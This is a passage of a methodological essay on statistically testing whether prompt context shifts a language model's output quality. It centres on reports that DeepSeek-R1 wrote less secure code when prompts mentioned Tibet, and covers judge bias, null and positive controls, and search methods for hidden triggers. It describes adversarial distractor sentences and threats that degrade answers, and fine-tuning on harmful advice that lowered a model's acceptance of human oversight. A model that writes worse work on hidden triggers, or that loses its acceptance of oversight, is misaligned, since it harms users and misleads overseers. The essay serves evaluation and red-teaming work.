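CrowdStrike's own data are just as inconclusive about the effect of mentioning Tibet. The rate was 22.8% for control systems in general and 27.2% for those in Tibet, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 11. The mention may have no effect, or it may do more harm than the headline figure suggests.

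Ruling out a small shift takes many outputs. If the baseline rate is 19% and there is no true effect, a tester needs about 1,050 outputs per prompt for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point shift, and about 2,900 for a 3-point shift.

The tester has to choose the limit before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick one just wide enough to contain the interval. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) tested cheaper ways of running models and set the limit in advance at 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale. One model passed when its parameters were stored with 4 bits each instead of 16. A 3-bit version did not pass, losing 0.5 points on English prose and 1.1 on difficult mathematics problems. Kaplan did not set limits in advance for a later study of behaviour. That study reports the smallest limit each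 result would have passed, so that readers can decide whether it is small enough.

### Testing the test

All these calculations assume that the software works and that the analysis suits the data. Kaplan checks both assumptions by measuring differences of known size, as a laboratory checks a scale first empty and then with a standard weight.

A null test checks a measurement on a case where there is no true difference to find. In the study of cheaper methods, the unmodified model answered each of 220 prompts twice, and an LLM judge scored both sets of answers. Because the same model produced both sets, the true difference between them is zero, whatever the judge's biases. The measured difference was −0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08.

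A second null test used speculative decoding, in which a faster model drafts the text and the full model accepts or rejects each piece of it. Under the strict acceptance rule, speculative decoding speeds up generation without changing how likely any output is, so the scores should not change. During development, this test exposed two faults in Kaplan's software that would have looked like changes in quality. On a model from Meta, the final test gave a difference of −0.14, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.01. The interval excludes zero, which could be due to a small remaining fault or to chance, since about one in twenty such intervals misses the true value.

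The study of behaviour ran many more null tests. Each of 40 versions of the models twice answered 35 harmful requests and 30 questions on each of two traits, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, with six paraphrases of each question. Kaplan analysed whole questions rather than separate paraphrases because answers to paraphrases of the same question are correlated. For each measure, about two of the 40 intervals should exclude zero by chance. Two did for self-interest, one for oversight and none for harmful requests.

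A positive control, a case where the tester knows there is an effect, shows whether a test can detect one. Kaplan trained models on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that gave subtly harmful advice. When all of the advice was harmful, good answers about self-interest fell by 12 points compared with a model trained only on correct advice (95% interval 8 to 17). The smallest change the test would usually detect was about 3 points for a model that reasoned before answering and 6.5 to 11 points for models that did not.

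The positive controls also showed that a narrow interval around zero does not rule out a shift under settings that the tester did not try. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model that reasoned before answering showed almost no change in self-interest (−1.2 points, with an interval from −3.2 to +1.4). With reasoning switched off, the same model's share of good answers was 30 points lower.

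Both checks would be easy to add to a test for quality shifts. For the null test, CrowdStrike could send the neutral prompt again as a 122nd version, which would take 250 requests, and analyse the results as if they came from a modifier. For a positive control, a tester could secretly replace 8% of the secure programs with ones known to be flawed and see whether the grading and analysis detect a difference of the right size.

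In a null test with two identical prompts, the true difference is zero on every task, so the choice of tasks adds no noise. An analysis could therefore pass the test while greatly understating how uncertain its results are for other tasks.

### Uncertainty that more data does not reduce

Standard errors usually leave out the variation that comes from choices held fixed throughout a test, such as which judge scores the outputs and how its instructions are worded. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated this variation for safety ratings and labels of political ideology. The usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included it, so the real uncertainty was two to three times what the usual standard errors indicated.

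Adding more items makes this problem worse, because the usual interval narrows around a figure that still depends on the choice of judge, so it contains the true value less often. In Messing's safety example of 141 model responses, differences in strictness among three judges accounted for 44% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompt wordings cut the standard error roughly in half, at nine times the cost. A design that cost 120 times as much as the original reduced it by only another 5%.

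These figures describe the uncertainty in a single score. A paired difference should be less affected, because any strictness the judge applies equally under both prompts cancels out. Doubling or tripling the standard error of CrowdStrike's 8.2-point difference would therefore probably overcorrect. But CrowdStrike reports results from only one LLM judge, so its figures cannot show whether another judge would have found the same difference.

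## Does the difference lie in the output or in the grader?

A paired test compares scores, and every score depends on the grader as well as the output. CrowdStrike's 8.2-point rise could mean that DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code for a control system in Tibet, or that the LLM judge graded similar code more harshly. Collecting more outputs would not distinguish between the two explanations.

### What each grader can detect

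| Grader | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Wrong results on the tested inputs | Security holes that leave those results unchanged |
| Code scanner | Known dangerous patterns | Flaws outside its rules |
| Exploit tests | Holes that the chosen attacks can get through | Holes that need a different attack |
| LLM judge with a rubric | Many kinds of flaw, including unusual ones | Depends on the model and its instructions |
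| Pairwise LLM judge | Which of two outputs is better | Whether either output is good enough |
| Human expert | Flaws that depend on how people will use the code | Depends on the expert's knowledge and standards |

Unit tests are good at finding wrong answers but can pass insecure code. *DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes two programs that receive a malicious file path. One rejects the path at once, while the other tries to open the file and fails. Both return the same empty result, so a test that checks only results cannot distinguish them. The best of ten models passed the functional tests on nearly 39% of Python tasks, but wrote code that was both correct and secure on fewer than 15%.

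Security scanners look for insecure patterns in code without running it. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two popular scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, with human reviewers on 1,080 programs by GPT-4o. The reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure and Semgrep cleared 60%, but they often disagreed about which ones. Semgrep caught only 54% of the programs that the reviewers called vulnerable, and CodeQL caught 34%. About half of Semgrep's warnings were about programs that the reviewers called secure.

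Some types of flaw escape scanners almost completely. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) used the scanners Semgrep and Bandit to test whether models write less secure code for sectors such as energy, defence and nuclear power. It found no significant effect, with 14.0% of programs flagged for neutral prompts and 11.4% for the sectors. But the scanners flagged nothing under any prompt for six of the nine tasks, so they could not have detected a shift there. The researchers read 90 of the programs from those six tasks and found that 24 were vulnerable, including 14 of the 15 they read from a task designed to test for cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser.

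Exploit tests attack the running program. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) gave an AI agent 654 Python samples that Bandit and Semgrep had cleared, and had it look for flaws and write attacks. The agent fully or partly confirmed a vulnerability in 95 samples (14.5%). Many samples came from collections of deliberately insecure code, so the rate in ordinary code may be lower. A failed attack is weak evidence of security, because a better one might have worked.

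An LLM judge can look for flaws that no scanner rule describes. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that a small model trained as a judge identified insecure code much better than scanners did, including on 142 human-labelled programs. But that judge had special training, so the result does not show that a general-purpose model with a rubric would do as well.

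Pairwise judging, which Zhou and Ackerman used for essays and incident reports, can detect differences too small to change a mark out of five, but it can also produce contradictions. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) discusses cases in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A test with a neutral prompt, a placebo and a modifier has three outputs per task, which is enough for such a cycle. To address this, Huang, Sun and Yang reword each prompt several times and discard the versions that produce too many cycles.

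### How far experts agree

Human experts are the usual standard for checking other graders, but they often disagree. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), two experienced software engineers labelled 50 programs as secure or not secure and agreed on only 33. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.36. The engineers differed mainly in how strict they were. An LLM judge agreed with each engineer slightly more often than the engineers agreed with each other (74% and 72%, against 66%).

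People seem to agree more when they are asked a narrower question. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran each checked their 90 programs for one named type of flaw and agreed on 83% (kappa 0.62). Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers also looked for one named flaw per program and had a kappa of 0.94, though some of that agreement may have come from discussion. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students judged whether 50 reported flaws matched known vulnerabilities and agreed on all 50. An LLM judge agreed with them on 48. The comparison is rough because these studies used different people and code, but it suggests that a grader needs a specific question for each task rather than a general one about security.

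How often graders agree also depends on the type of flaw. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) compared three security experts with a set of automated tools on 300 pieces of code. The experts and tools agreed on 94% of cases involving injection attacks, which leave obvious patterns in code, but on only 78% of those involving unsafe file paths.

### How grading errors shrink a real difference

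Suppose that a share $\pi$ of outputs is truly bad. The grader's sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of bad outputs it flags, and its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of good outputs it clears. The share it flags overall is

$$p = Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi) = (1-Sp) + (Se+Sp-1)\,\pi$$

If $Se$ and $Sp$ are the same with and without the modifier, the false-alarm term $(1-Sp)$ cancels when the tester subtracts one rate from the other:

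$$p_m - p_0 = (Se+Sp-1)(\pi_m-\pi_0)$$

The multiplier $Se+Sp-1$ is Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random. If $Se$ and $Sp$ are both 0.9, $J$ is 0.8, and a true difference of 10 points appears as 8. Firouzi and Ghafari's figures imply that Semgrep had a specificity of about 0.69 and a $J$ of about 0.23, so a true difference of 10 points would appear as about 2.

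Errors of this kind make a real shift harder to detect but do not create a false one. They can greatly increase the number of outputs a test needs. With a perfect grader, a true rise from 19% to 27.2% takes about 410 outputs per prompt to detect reliably. It takes about 740 if $Se$ and $Sp$ are both 0.9, and about 10,000 with Semgrep's error rates.

### How grading errors create a difference from nothing

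The false alarms no longer cancel if the grader makes more of them under one prompt than the other. This is differential grading error. Suppose that 15% of programs are truly vulnerable under both prompts and that the judge always catches 90% of them. With the neutral prompt it wrongly flags 10% of secure programs, and with the modifier it wrongly flags 15%. The observed rates are

$$p_0 = 0.9 \times 0.15 + 0.10 \times 0.85 = 22.0\%$$

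$$p_m = 0.9 \times 0.15 + 0.15 \times 0.85 \approx 26.3\%$$

With this judge, the observed rate rises by about 4 points when the code is no worse. That is almost as large as the 4.4-point gap between control systems in general and those in Tibet. A drop in the judge's false-alarm rate can also hide a real effect. If the false-alarm rate fell from 10% to 5%, a true rise from 15% to 20% would leave the observed rate unchanged at 22%.

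Since most of the programs are secure, false alarms affect the observed rate more than missed flaws do. A one-point rise in the false-alarm rate adds 0.85 points to the observed rate, while a one-point rise in sensitivity adds 0.15.

Real judges can have very different error rates for different sets of answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two LLM judges mark answers from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the first judge's marks put it 12.7 points behind and the second's put it 11.5 behind. The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. With the first judge, $J$ was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

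Fiedler compared two models, whose outputs probably differ more than one model's outputs do under two prompts. But a modifier can change how a model writes, and a judge may react to that change.

### What CrowdStrike's check of its judge can show

To check the judge, a CrowdStrike annotator scored 85 randomly chosen outputs. CrowdStrike reports that the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89. (F1 combines the share of vulnerable programs the judge caught with the share of its warnings that were right.)

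An accuracy of 91% on 85 outputs means eight mistakes. CrowdStrike does not say how many were missed flaws and how many were false alarms, but the two scores limit the possible values of $Se$ and $Sp$. If all eight were missed flaws, $Se$ was about 0.8 and $Sp$ was 1; if all were false alarms, $Se$ was 1 and $Sp$ was about 0.85. In either case $J$ was at least about 0.8, so if the error rates were the same for every prompt, the true rise was larger than the measured 8.2 points, but at most about 10 points.

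The true baseline is much less certain. An observed rate of 19% would mean that about 24% of programs were vulnerable if all the mistakes were missed flaws, but only about 5% if they were all false alarms.

The figures also imply that the annotator called between 36% and 49% of the 85 outputs vulnerable, far above the 19% and 27.2% that CrowdStrike reports for R1. The sample may have included code from weaker models, or CrowdStrike may have calculated F1 in an unusual way. If much of the sample came from other models, it is a less direct check of how well the judge graded R1.

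The check's biggest weakness is that CrowdStrike gives no separate figures for outputs with and without modifiers. There were 121 versions of the prompt, so a random sample of 85 outputs averages fewer than one per version. If 15% of programs were vulnerable under both prompts, the false-alarm rate would have to rise by about 10 points to create the whole 8.2-point difference. This check could not have found even a bias that large, because detecting a rise in false alarms from 8% to 18% would require hand-labelling about 175 secure programs from each prompt.

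### Why one baseline was 19% and the other 85%

In Kroiz and Singh's test, a modifier could add few vulnerable programs because 85% of the baseline code was already graded vulnerable. CrowdStrike's rise from 19% to 27.2% would result if mentioning the Tibetan control system made about one in ten otherwise secure programs vulnerable. The same effect in Kroiz and Singh's test, where only 15% of the baseline was graded secure, would raise the vulnerability rate by just 1.5 percentage points.

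The result is much the same if the 85% came from an overly strict judge. Suppose the true rates were still 19% and 27.2%, and the judge caught every vulnerable program but also flagged enough secure ones to raise the baseline to 85%. Its $J$ would be about 0.19, so the 8.2-point rise would again appear as 1.5 points. Kroiz and Singh had 100 programs per prompt, but detecting a rise that small from an 85% baseline would take more than 8,000.

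The baselines may differ for several reasons, including the cut-off for calling a program vulnerable. Kroiz and Singh used a score of 3 or more out of 5, while CrowdStrike does not state its cut-off. If CrowdStrike counted only scores of 4 and 5, the two teams could have reported very different rates for identical programs.

Their judges' standards may also have differed. The two engineers who agreed on 33 of 50 programs used the same definition, but the vulnerability rates they reported could have differed by up to 34 points, about half of the 66-point gap here.

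The tasks probably matter too, because many of Kroiz and Singh's were short requests with a well-known insecure solution, such as looking up a user in a database by name. If the commenter who called R1's answers insecure was right, the high baseline came mostly from the tasks or the model rather than from false alarms.

Anyone repeating the test could run the neutral prompt first and replace tasks that R1 nearly always gets wrong. Publishing how many programs received each score would also help, because a program that goes from 3 to 5 on this scale is much worse but doesn't change the number counted as vulnerable.

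Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's study had a similar ceiling on one task, which asked for code that loads saved data. The scanners flagged all 25 programs from the neutral prompt, so the share flagged could only fall. It fell to 88.3% with the sector prompts. This task accounts for about half of the study's apparent improvement.

### When the grader can tell which prompt was used

In a blinded test, the grader does not know which prompt produced an output. Hiding the prompt is often not enough, because the output may reveal it. For example, about 65% of Gemini's replies contained greetings that would show the prompt had included a persona. Gupta and colleagues also found that 32.5% of the replies contained at least four words in the persona's native language. Replies to the neutral prompt almost never contained either.

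A greeting is unlikely to affect a unit test. But Gupta and colleagues warn that text in another language could change the line counts used in their maintainability score, which would make the code look less maintainable even if the program were the same.

An LLM judge could react to such marks in more ways. If a comment mentions a control system, the judge may hold the code to a higher standard than it would a hobby project. The judge may also have learned its own associations with Tibet or Falun Gong, in which case a test of R1 could measure the judge's bias. CrowdStrike does not say whether its judge saw the system prompt.

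In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) had seven LLM judges score the same stored answers, first with the name of the model that wrote them hidden and then with it shown. On political questions, Llama 3.3 scored answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 1.56 points higher when the name was shown, but this result is based on only nine answers. On factual questions, scores changed significantly for only one of the 18 combinations of judge and model, which is about what chance would produce. Some scores rose and others fell, and the study does not appear to correct for the number of comparisons. The direction of the changes is also uncertain, because the paper's formula subtracts the scores in the opposite order from its text. This is weak evidence that identity matters, and it concerns the model's identity rather than the user's.

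Pardasani and Singh also describe earlier work in which judges gave higher scores to answers with fake citations and to unchanged answers labelled "refined". A judge could likewise miss the flaws in R1's payment handler because the code came with a claim that it followed PayPal's best practices.

Length can also reveal the prompt, or it can affect the score directly. Most of the models in Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's study wrote 15% to 45% more when the prompt described a sector. A longer program gives a scanner more chances to raise a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm is 10% for a program of normal length and grows in proportion to length, it is about 14% for a program 45% longer. A rise close to this produced the false 4-point difference in the earlier example. But in this study the scanners flagged the longer programs slightly less often, so length was evidently not the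 main influence.

LLM judges may instead give longer answers higher scores because they can look more thorough. Fiedler cites a version of AlpacaEval that controls for length to reduce bias. But AlpacaEval uses an LLM to compare replies to general instructions, so its bias may not carry over to judging the security of code. A tester can check by adding harmless code to some secure programs and having the judge grade both the original and longer versions.

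### Finding and correcting the errors

The easiest precaution is to send the judge only the code, without greetings, explanations or comments, and to replace revealing names such as `tibet_bank` with neutral ones. The tester should make the same kinds of edit to outputs from both prompts, then rerun the unit tests in case the edits broke something. To check whether the blinding worked, the tester can give another model equal numbers of programs from each prompt and ask it to guess which prompt produced each one. If it is right much more than half the time, the programs still contain clues about their prompts.

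The tester can also directly measure how the judge reacts to traces of the prompt's context, by adding a comment about a Tibetan bank to programs from the neutral prompt and having the judge grade them again. The code is otherwise identical, so any consistent change in the scores comes from the judge. This is easier than labelling hundreds of programs by hand, but it tests only the traces that the tester thought to add.

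People still need to label a random sample of outputs from each prompt, without seeing the judge's verdicts, to check for other differences in grading. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) showed the verdict, which the paper acknowledges may have biased the human labels towards it.

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's human check was too small to settle whether the scanners' miss rate differed between the neutral and sector prompts. They read programs from tasks on which the scanners had found nothing, and 8 of 29 from the neutral prompt were vulnerable, compared with 6 of 32 from the sector prompts. The miss rate with the sector prompts could plausibly have been anywhere from 30 percentage points lower to 12 points higher than with the neutral prompt.

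With enough labels, the tester can correct the rates. Solving the earlier equation for $\pi$ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this formula to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in $Se$ and $Sp$. In the example of the false 4-point rise, correcting with each prompt's own error rates returns both 22.0% and 26.3% to 15%.

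Using the neutral prompt's error rates to correct both results would give 15% and about 20%, increasing the false difference from about 4 points to about 5. Fiedler found a more extreme case in the biology test, where correcting both models with shared error rates moved the first judge's estimate of Gemma's lead from −12.7 points to −33.0, although the true figure was +4.8.

Testers sometimes apply the same judge error rates to different kinds of comparison. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one pair of error rates to correct a judge's comparisons of peer reviews, including those between two human reviewers, although its labelled sample contained no comparisons between two humans. The paper calls the assumption that the same rates apply plausible but untested.

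The formula also fails when there are too few labels or the judge is too poor. In the study of recommenders, one specificity estimate was based on three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates that used it were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that missed about four-fifths of the known types of fault. When such a judge reports no faults, the true rate could still be high, and no formula can recover it without human labels.

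A newer method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise:

$$\hat\pi = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the share of the labelled sample that people called bad, and the bracket is the difference between the judge's rate on all the outputs and its rate on the labelled ones. The weight $\lambda$ is smaller for a poor judge. Suppose people call 16% of 200 programs vulnerable, while the judge flags 28% of the same 200 and 26% of the full set. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 16 + (26 − 28) = 14%. The tester calculates this estimate separately for each prompt.

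PPI++ was the most reliable of the methods Fiedler compared, but it was still far off in the worst case, biology, where it correctly put Gemma ahead but by about 14 points instead of 4.8. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes instead to set limits on how inaccurate the judge could be.

All these corrections reduce bias but add uncertainty. With the error rates from the false 4-point rise, 1,500 judged programs and 200 human labels for each prompt, the corrected difference would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. That might be barely precise enough to confirm an effect as large as the one CrowdStrike reported, but it is far too imprecise to detect the 4.4-point difference between control systems in general and those in Tibet. Better blinding and narrower questions are therefore worth trying before paying for thousands of labels.

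A second grader helps most if its errors have different causes from the first grader's. Two scanners may miss the same flaws. In Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's study, Bandit and Semgrep together flagged 515 programs, but Semgrep found nothing that Bandit had missed. Pourleyli and colleagues used the same language model to find flaws and to attack them, so both steps could have missed a type of flaw that the model could not recognize.

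Exploit tests and a blinded LLM judge make a better pair, because comments in the code cannot change whether an attack works. If the judge flags more flaws when the prompt includes the modifier, but the attacks do not succeed more often, either the judge is biased or the attacks could not reach the extra flaws. An expert who does not know the prompts can then read the programs on which the two graders disagree.

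## Searching for unknown triggers by prompting alone

A paired test needs a modifier to start with. If nobody knows which feature of a prompt causes a shift, the tester has to try many candidates. Detecting a rise in vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2% takes about 410 graded outputs per prompt. Testing 1,000 candidate phrases would take about 410,000 outputs, or about 1.25 million with a correction for 1,000 comparisons.

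Big shifts can be detected with far fewer outputs. If a trigger raised the rate from 19% to 60%, about 60 outputs per phrase would be enough even after the correction. Other methods can reduce the number of outputs further, but each requires an assumption about the trigger. For the simplest methods, the assumption is that the trigger is on a list the tester has already written.

### Crossing several features at once

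Changing the features on a list one at a time misses shifts that need two features together. With Claude 3 Opus, for example, the user's nationality and education each had little effect on the science score separately. If the two effects simply added up, the model would have answered 92.4% of questions correctly for a less educated Iranian, not 69.3%. A test must change both features to measure this 23-point interaction.

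A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen values. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) used one on 60 graduate economics problems. Each problem came with or without an irrelevant passage, and with or without a request for an explanation. Thirty-eight models answered all four versions five times, which produced 45,402 scored answers. Every answer helped measure the effects of both the passage and the request. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and the request raised it by about 6. The request did not noticeably reduce the passage's effect (the interaction was −1.4 points, with a standard error of 1.3).

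When there are many features, testers need far fewer outputs if they use each output to estimate several effects. Suppose a tester tosses a coin to decide whether to include each of ten details in a prompt. Among 820 prompts, each detail will be present in about 410 and absent from about 410, which is roughly enough to estimate all ten effects. Testing the details one by one against a neutral prompt would take 11 × 410 = 4,510 outputs.

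The reduction in outputs is smaller if the details work only in combination. A shift that needs two details together shows up at half strength in the average for each, because the other detail is missing half the time. A shift that needs three shows up at a quarter strength. The number of outputs needed grows with the square of the precision required, so the tester would need about four times as many outputs to detect a two-detail shift and 16 times as many to detect a three-detail shift.

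### Covering arrays

Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Four features with three values each have 81 combinations, and ten such features have 59,049. A covering array is a shorter list of tests that still includes every combination of values for any two features (or any three, or more, if the tester wants a stronger array). For four features with three values each, nine tests are enough to include every pair, as *A New Approach to Speed up Combinatorial Search Strategies* (2019) notes. Here is an array of that size for a coding prompt:

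| Prompt | Client | Place | Year | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bank | Tibet | 2024 | Student |
| 2 | Bank | Fiji | 2025 | Manager |
| 3 | Bank | Peru | 2026 | Engineer |
| 4 | Hospital | Tibet | 2025 | Engineer |
| 5 | Hospital | Fiji | 2026 | Student |
| 6 | Hospital | Peru | 2024 | Manager |
| 7 | Shop | Tibet | 2026 | Manager |
| 8 | Shop | Fiji | 2024 | Engineer |
| 9 | Shop | Peru | 2025 | Student |

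If the model writes worse code for hospitals in Tibet, prompt 4 will show it. But if the shift occurs only when the year is also 2024, none of the nine prompts will show it, because they include only a third of the possible combinations of three values. Any of the four values in prompt 4, or a combination of them, could cause a drop in quality on that prompt, so the tester has to investigate further to find the cause.

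The reduction in prompts grows with the number of features. Ten prompts can include every pair of values for as many as 126 yes/no features. Testers rarely need to construct the arrays themselves, since the US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains an online database of them, according to *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017).

For ordinary software, *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) cites research on real systems in which testing all pairs of settings would detect 70% of faults, all triples 90%, and all combinations of six 100%. A fault may still depend on more settings than a covering array combines, so *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) recommends adding random tests.

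Those percentages may not apply to language models, whose prompts have no fixed list of settings. A software fault also often shows up in a single run, whereas each row of this array needs several hundred graded outputs. At 410 outputs per row, the nine prompts need about 3,700, compared with about 33,000 for all 81 combinations.

### Testing many candidates in one prompt

Group testing finds a few defective items in a large set by testing many at once, as when a laboratory mixes blood samples and tests the mixture. A tester could similarly put many candidate trigger phrases in one prompt. If the prompt produces the quality shift, the tester splits the phrases in half, keeps the half that still produces it, and repeats. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten rounds are enough to find one trigger among 1,000 phrases.

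Finding several triggers takes more tests than finding one. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (2021) describes a method by Hwang that finds $k$ defective items among $n$ in about $k \log_2(n/k)$ tests, plus a number of extra tests proportional to $k$. For five triggers among 1,000 phrases, the main term is about 38 tests.

That method assumes every test result is correct. When outputs are random, the tester can compare the two halves directly and keep the one that produces flawed code more often. To have a 95% chance of choosing correctly in all ten rounds, the tester must be right 99.5% of the time in each. Detecting a rise in flawed code from 19% to 27.2% that reliably takes about 350 outputs per half, or 7,000 for the whole search. Comparing halves with the same number of phrases also keeps prompt length from affecting the result.

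| Search for one trigger among 1,000 phrases | Graded outputs needed |
|---|---|
| Test each phrase alone, corrected for 1,000 comparisons | 1,250,000 |
| Test 100 groups of ten, then split the worst group | 100,000 |
| Split all 1,000 phrases repeatedly | 7,000 |

Putting many candidate triggers in one prompt uses the fewest prompts, but it is also the least realistic way to search. A prompt that lists 500 clients doesn't make a request on behalf of any of them, so a trigger that works by describing the client may have no effect. Another phrase in the list might cancel the trigger's effect, or the clutter might make the code so bad that the trigger cannot make it noticeably worse.

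*Group Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, covers methods for tests that sometimes give wrong results. Those methods help with random errors, but if one phrase always hides the effect of another, rerunning the same mixture will not reveal the hidden effect, though regrouping the phrases might. Groups of about ten are a sensible compromise because a company profile or a user's biography can plausibly contain that many details.

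### Shrinking a prompt that shows the shift

A tester may have a long prompt that clearly produces worse work but not know which part is responsible. Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller developed for ordinary software in the late 1990s, removes parts of an input for as long as the failure persists. Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt used it to reduce an 896-line web page that crashed a browser to the single line that caused the crash.

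Suppose a system prompt contains eight details about a client, and the model writes worse code only when details 3 and 6 are both present. The search could go as follows:

1. Test each half alone. Neither details 1–4 nor details 5–8 produce the shift, so the cause must involve both halves.
2. Remove one pair at a time. The shift survives without details 1 and 2 and without 7 and 8, but disappears without 3 and 4 or without 5 and 6. Details 3 to 6 remain.
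3. Remove single details. The shift survives without 4 and without 5, but disappears without 3 or without 6.

Ten tests have found both details. Repeated halving would have stopped at the first step, because neither half shows the shift by itself. The result is minimal only in the sense that removing either detail makes the shift disappear. The original prompt may contain another, shorter trigger.

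The task has to stay in every version, and each test still needs hundreds of outputs unless the shift is large. With too few outputs, a shift can seem to disappear by chance, which leads the tester to keep a detail that doesn't matter.

Comparing control systems in Tibet with control systems in general is one step of this kind. CrowdStrike's web application prompt, which contains several sensitive terms about Uyghurs, would be a better place to start. It reportedly produced severe flaws every time, so a tester could remove one term at a time and run few repeats of each version.

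### Searches that learn from earlier results

The methods above follow a fixed plan, whereas an adaptive search uses each result to choose what to try next. One example is a contextual bandit, a program that repeatedly chooses among several options and learns which ones work best in which situations.

*Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (Spieker and Gotlieb, 2019) used a contextual bandit to test image-recognition models. For each picture, the bandit chose one of seven changes, such as blurring the picture or turning it upside down, and earned a reward if the model's answer changed. It made a tenth of its choices at random, so it kept trying changes that had earned little reward. On 10,000 pictures, one model was 96.6% accurate with no change, 72.9% with changes chosen at random, and 54.0% with changes chosen by the bandit.

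These were easy conditions for a bandit. Turning a picture upside down changed the model's answer 51% of the time and mirroring it only 3%, so the bandit had a large difference to learn from, and each trial gave a definite result. In a test for quality shifts, the bandit could learn that mentioning a place affects payment code but not sorting code. But its reward would be a noisy grade, and it would learn nothing about a trigger until one of its trials included that trigger.

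Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, searched for the best set of text changes for testing language models. They started with 240 metamorphic relations, many of which alter letters or words, and applied up to four to the same text. Their genetic algorithms kept the sets that caused the most failures at the lowest cost, combined them, altered them at random and repeated the process. The models had to summarise texts and classify them as positive or negative.

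All four of their algorithms beat random search on both Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. A single run of the best one took 12 to 18 hours on the simpler task, about three times as long as the others. A few changes dominated the results with both models, including replacing letters with digits ("m33t" for "meet"), adding random words and substituting synonyms. Combinations made up only about a third of what the algorithms selected, which suggests trying simple changes first. Some failures may have been false alarms, because random words and synonyms can alter a text's meaning.

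### Optimised distractions

A search can also generate new text rather than choose from a list. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for irrelevant sentences that make models fail at mathematics. GPT-4o rewrote each problem up to 20 times, trying to make DeepSeek-V3 answer it wrongly. V3 is cheaper to run than their actual target, DeepSeek-R1. The search succeeded on 574 of 1,618 problems, and R1 also answered 114 of those rewritten problems wrongly.

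When the researchers checked the successful rewrites by hand, only 60% had kept the original meaning, even though the search included a step meant to reject the others. An attacker model rewarded for lower scores will often change the task, so such a search needs a strict check that the changes are irrelevant to the task.

From the valid rewrites, they took three sentences that could follow any problem: advice to save 20% of one's earnings, the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They tried these on 225 new problems. R1's error rate was 1.5% without the added sentences and 4.5% with them, counting a problem as failed if any of the three led to a wrong answer.

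That threefold increase is weaker evidence than it seems, because three sentences give the model three chances to fail. Three independent tries with a 1.5% error rate would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time. Real errors tend to fall on the same hard problems, so chance would probably produce fewer, but a fair baseline would also allow three tries. Taken separately, the savings advice multiplied R1's errors by 1.7, the question about 175 doubled them, and the cat sentence that gave the paper its title apparently made no difference. The question about 175 is also a misleading hint rather than irrelevant text.

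The sentences had a clearer effect on length. R1's answers were at least twice as long in 16% of cases, compared with 10% for OpenAI's o1 and 6% for o3-mini.

An optimised search can take few questions when the effect is large, although the evidence here comes from threats rather than irrelevant text. Chaudhary needed at most ten rounds of 20 questions to find the threats that made models answer arithmetic questions wrongly. The wording that worked for arithmetic also worked unchanged on another set of mathematics problems, lowering Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy from 95% to 18%.

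Knowing which words a model relies on makes the search for triggers more efficient. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) added empty phrases to questions for a model that looked up answers in tables. Phrases containing words that the model associated with particular operations cut its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, while phrases without such words cut it only to 27.1%. A tester who tried only the second kind would have thought the model fairly robust.

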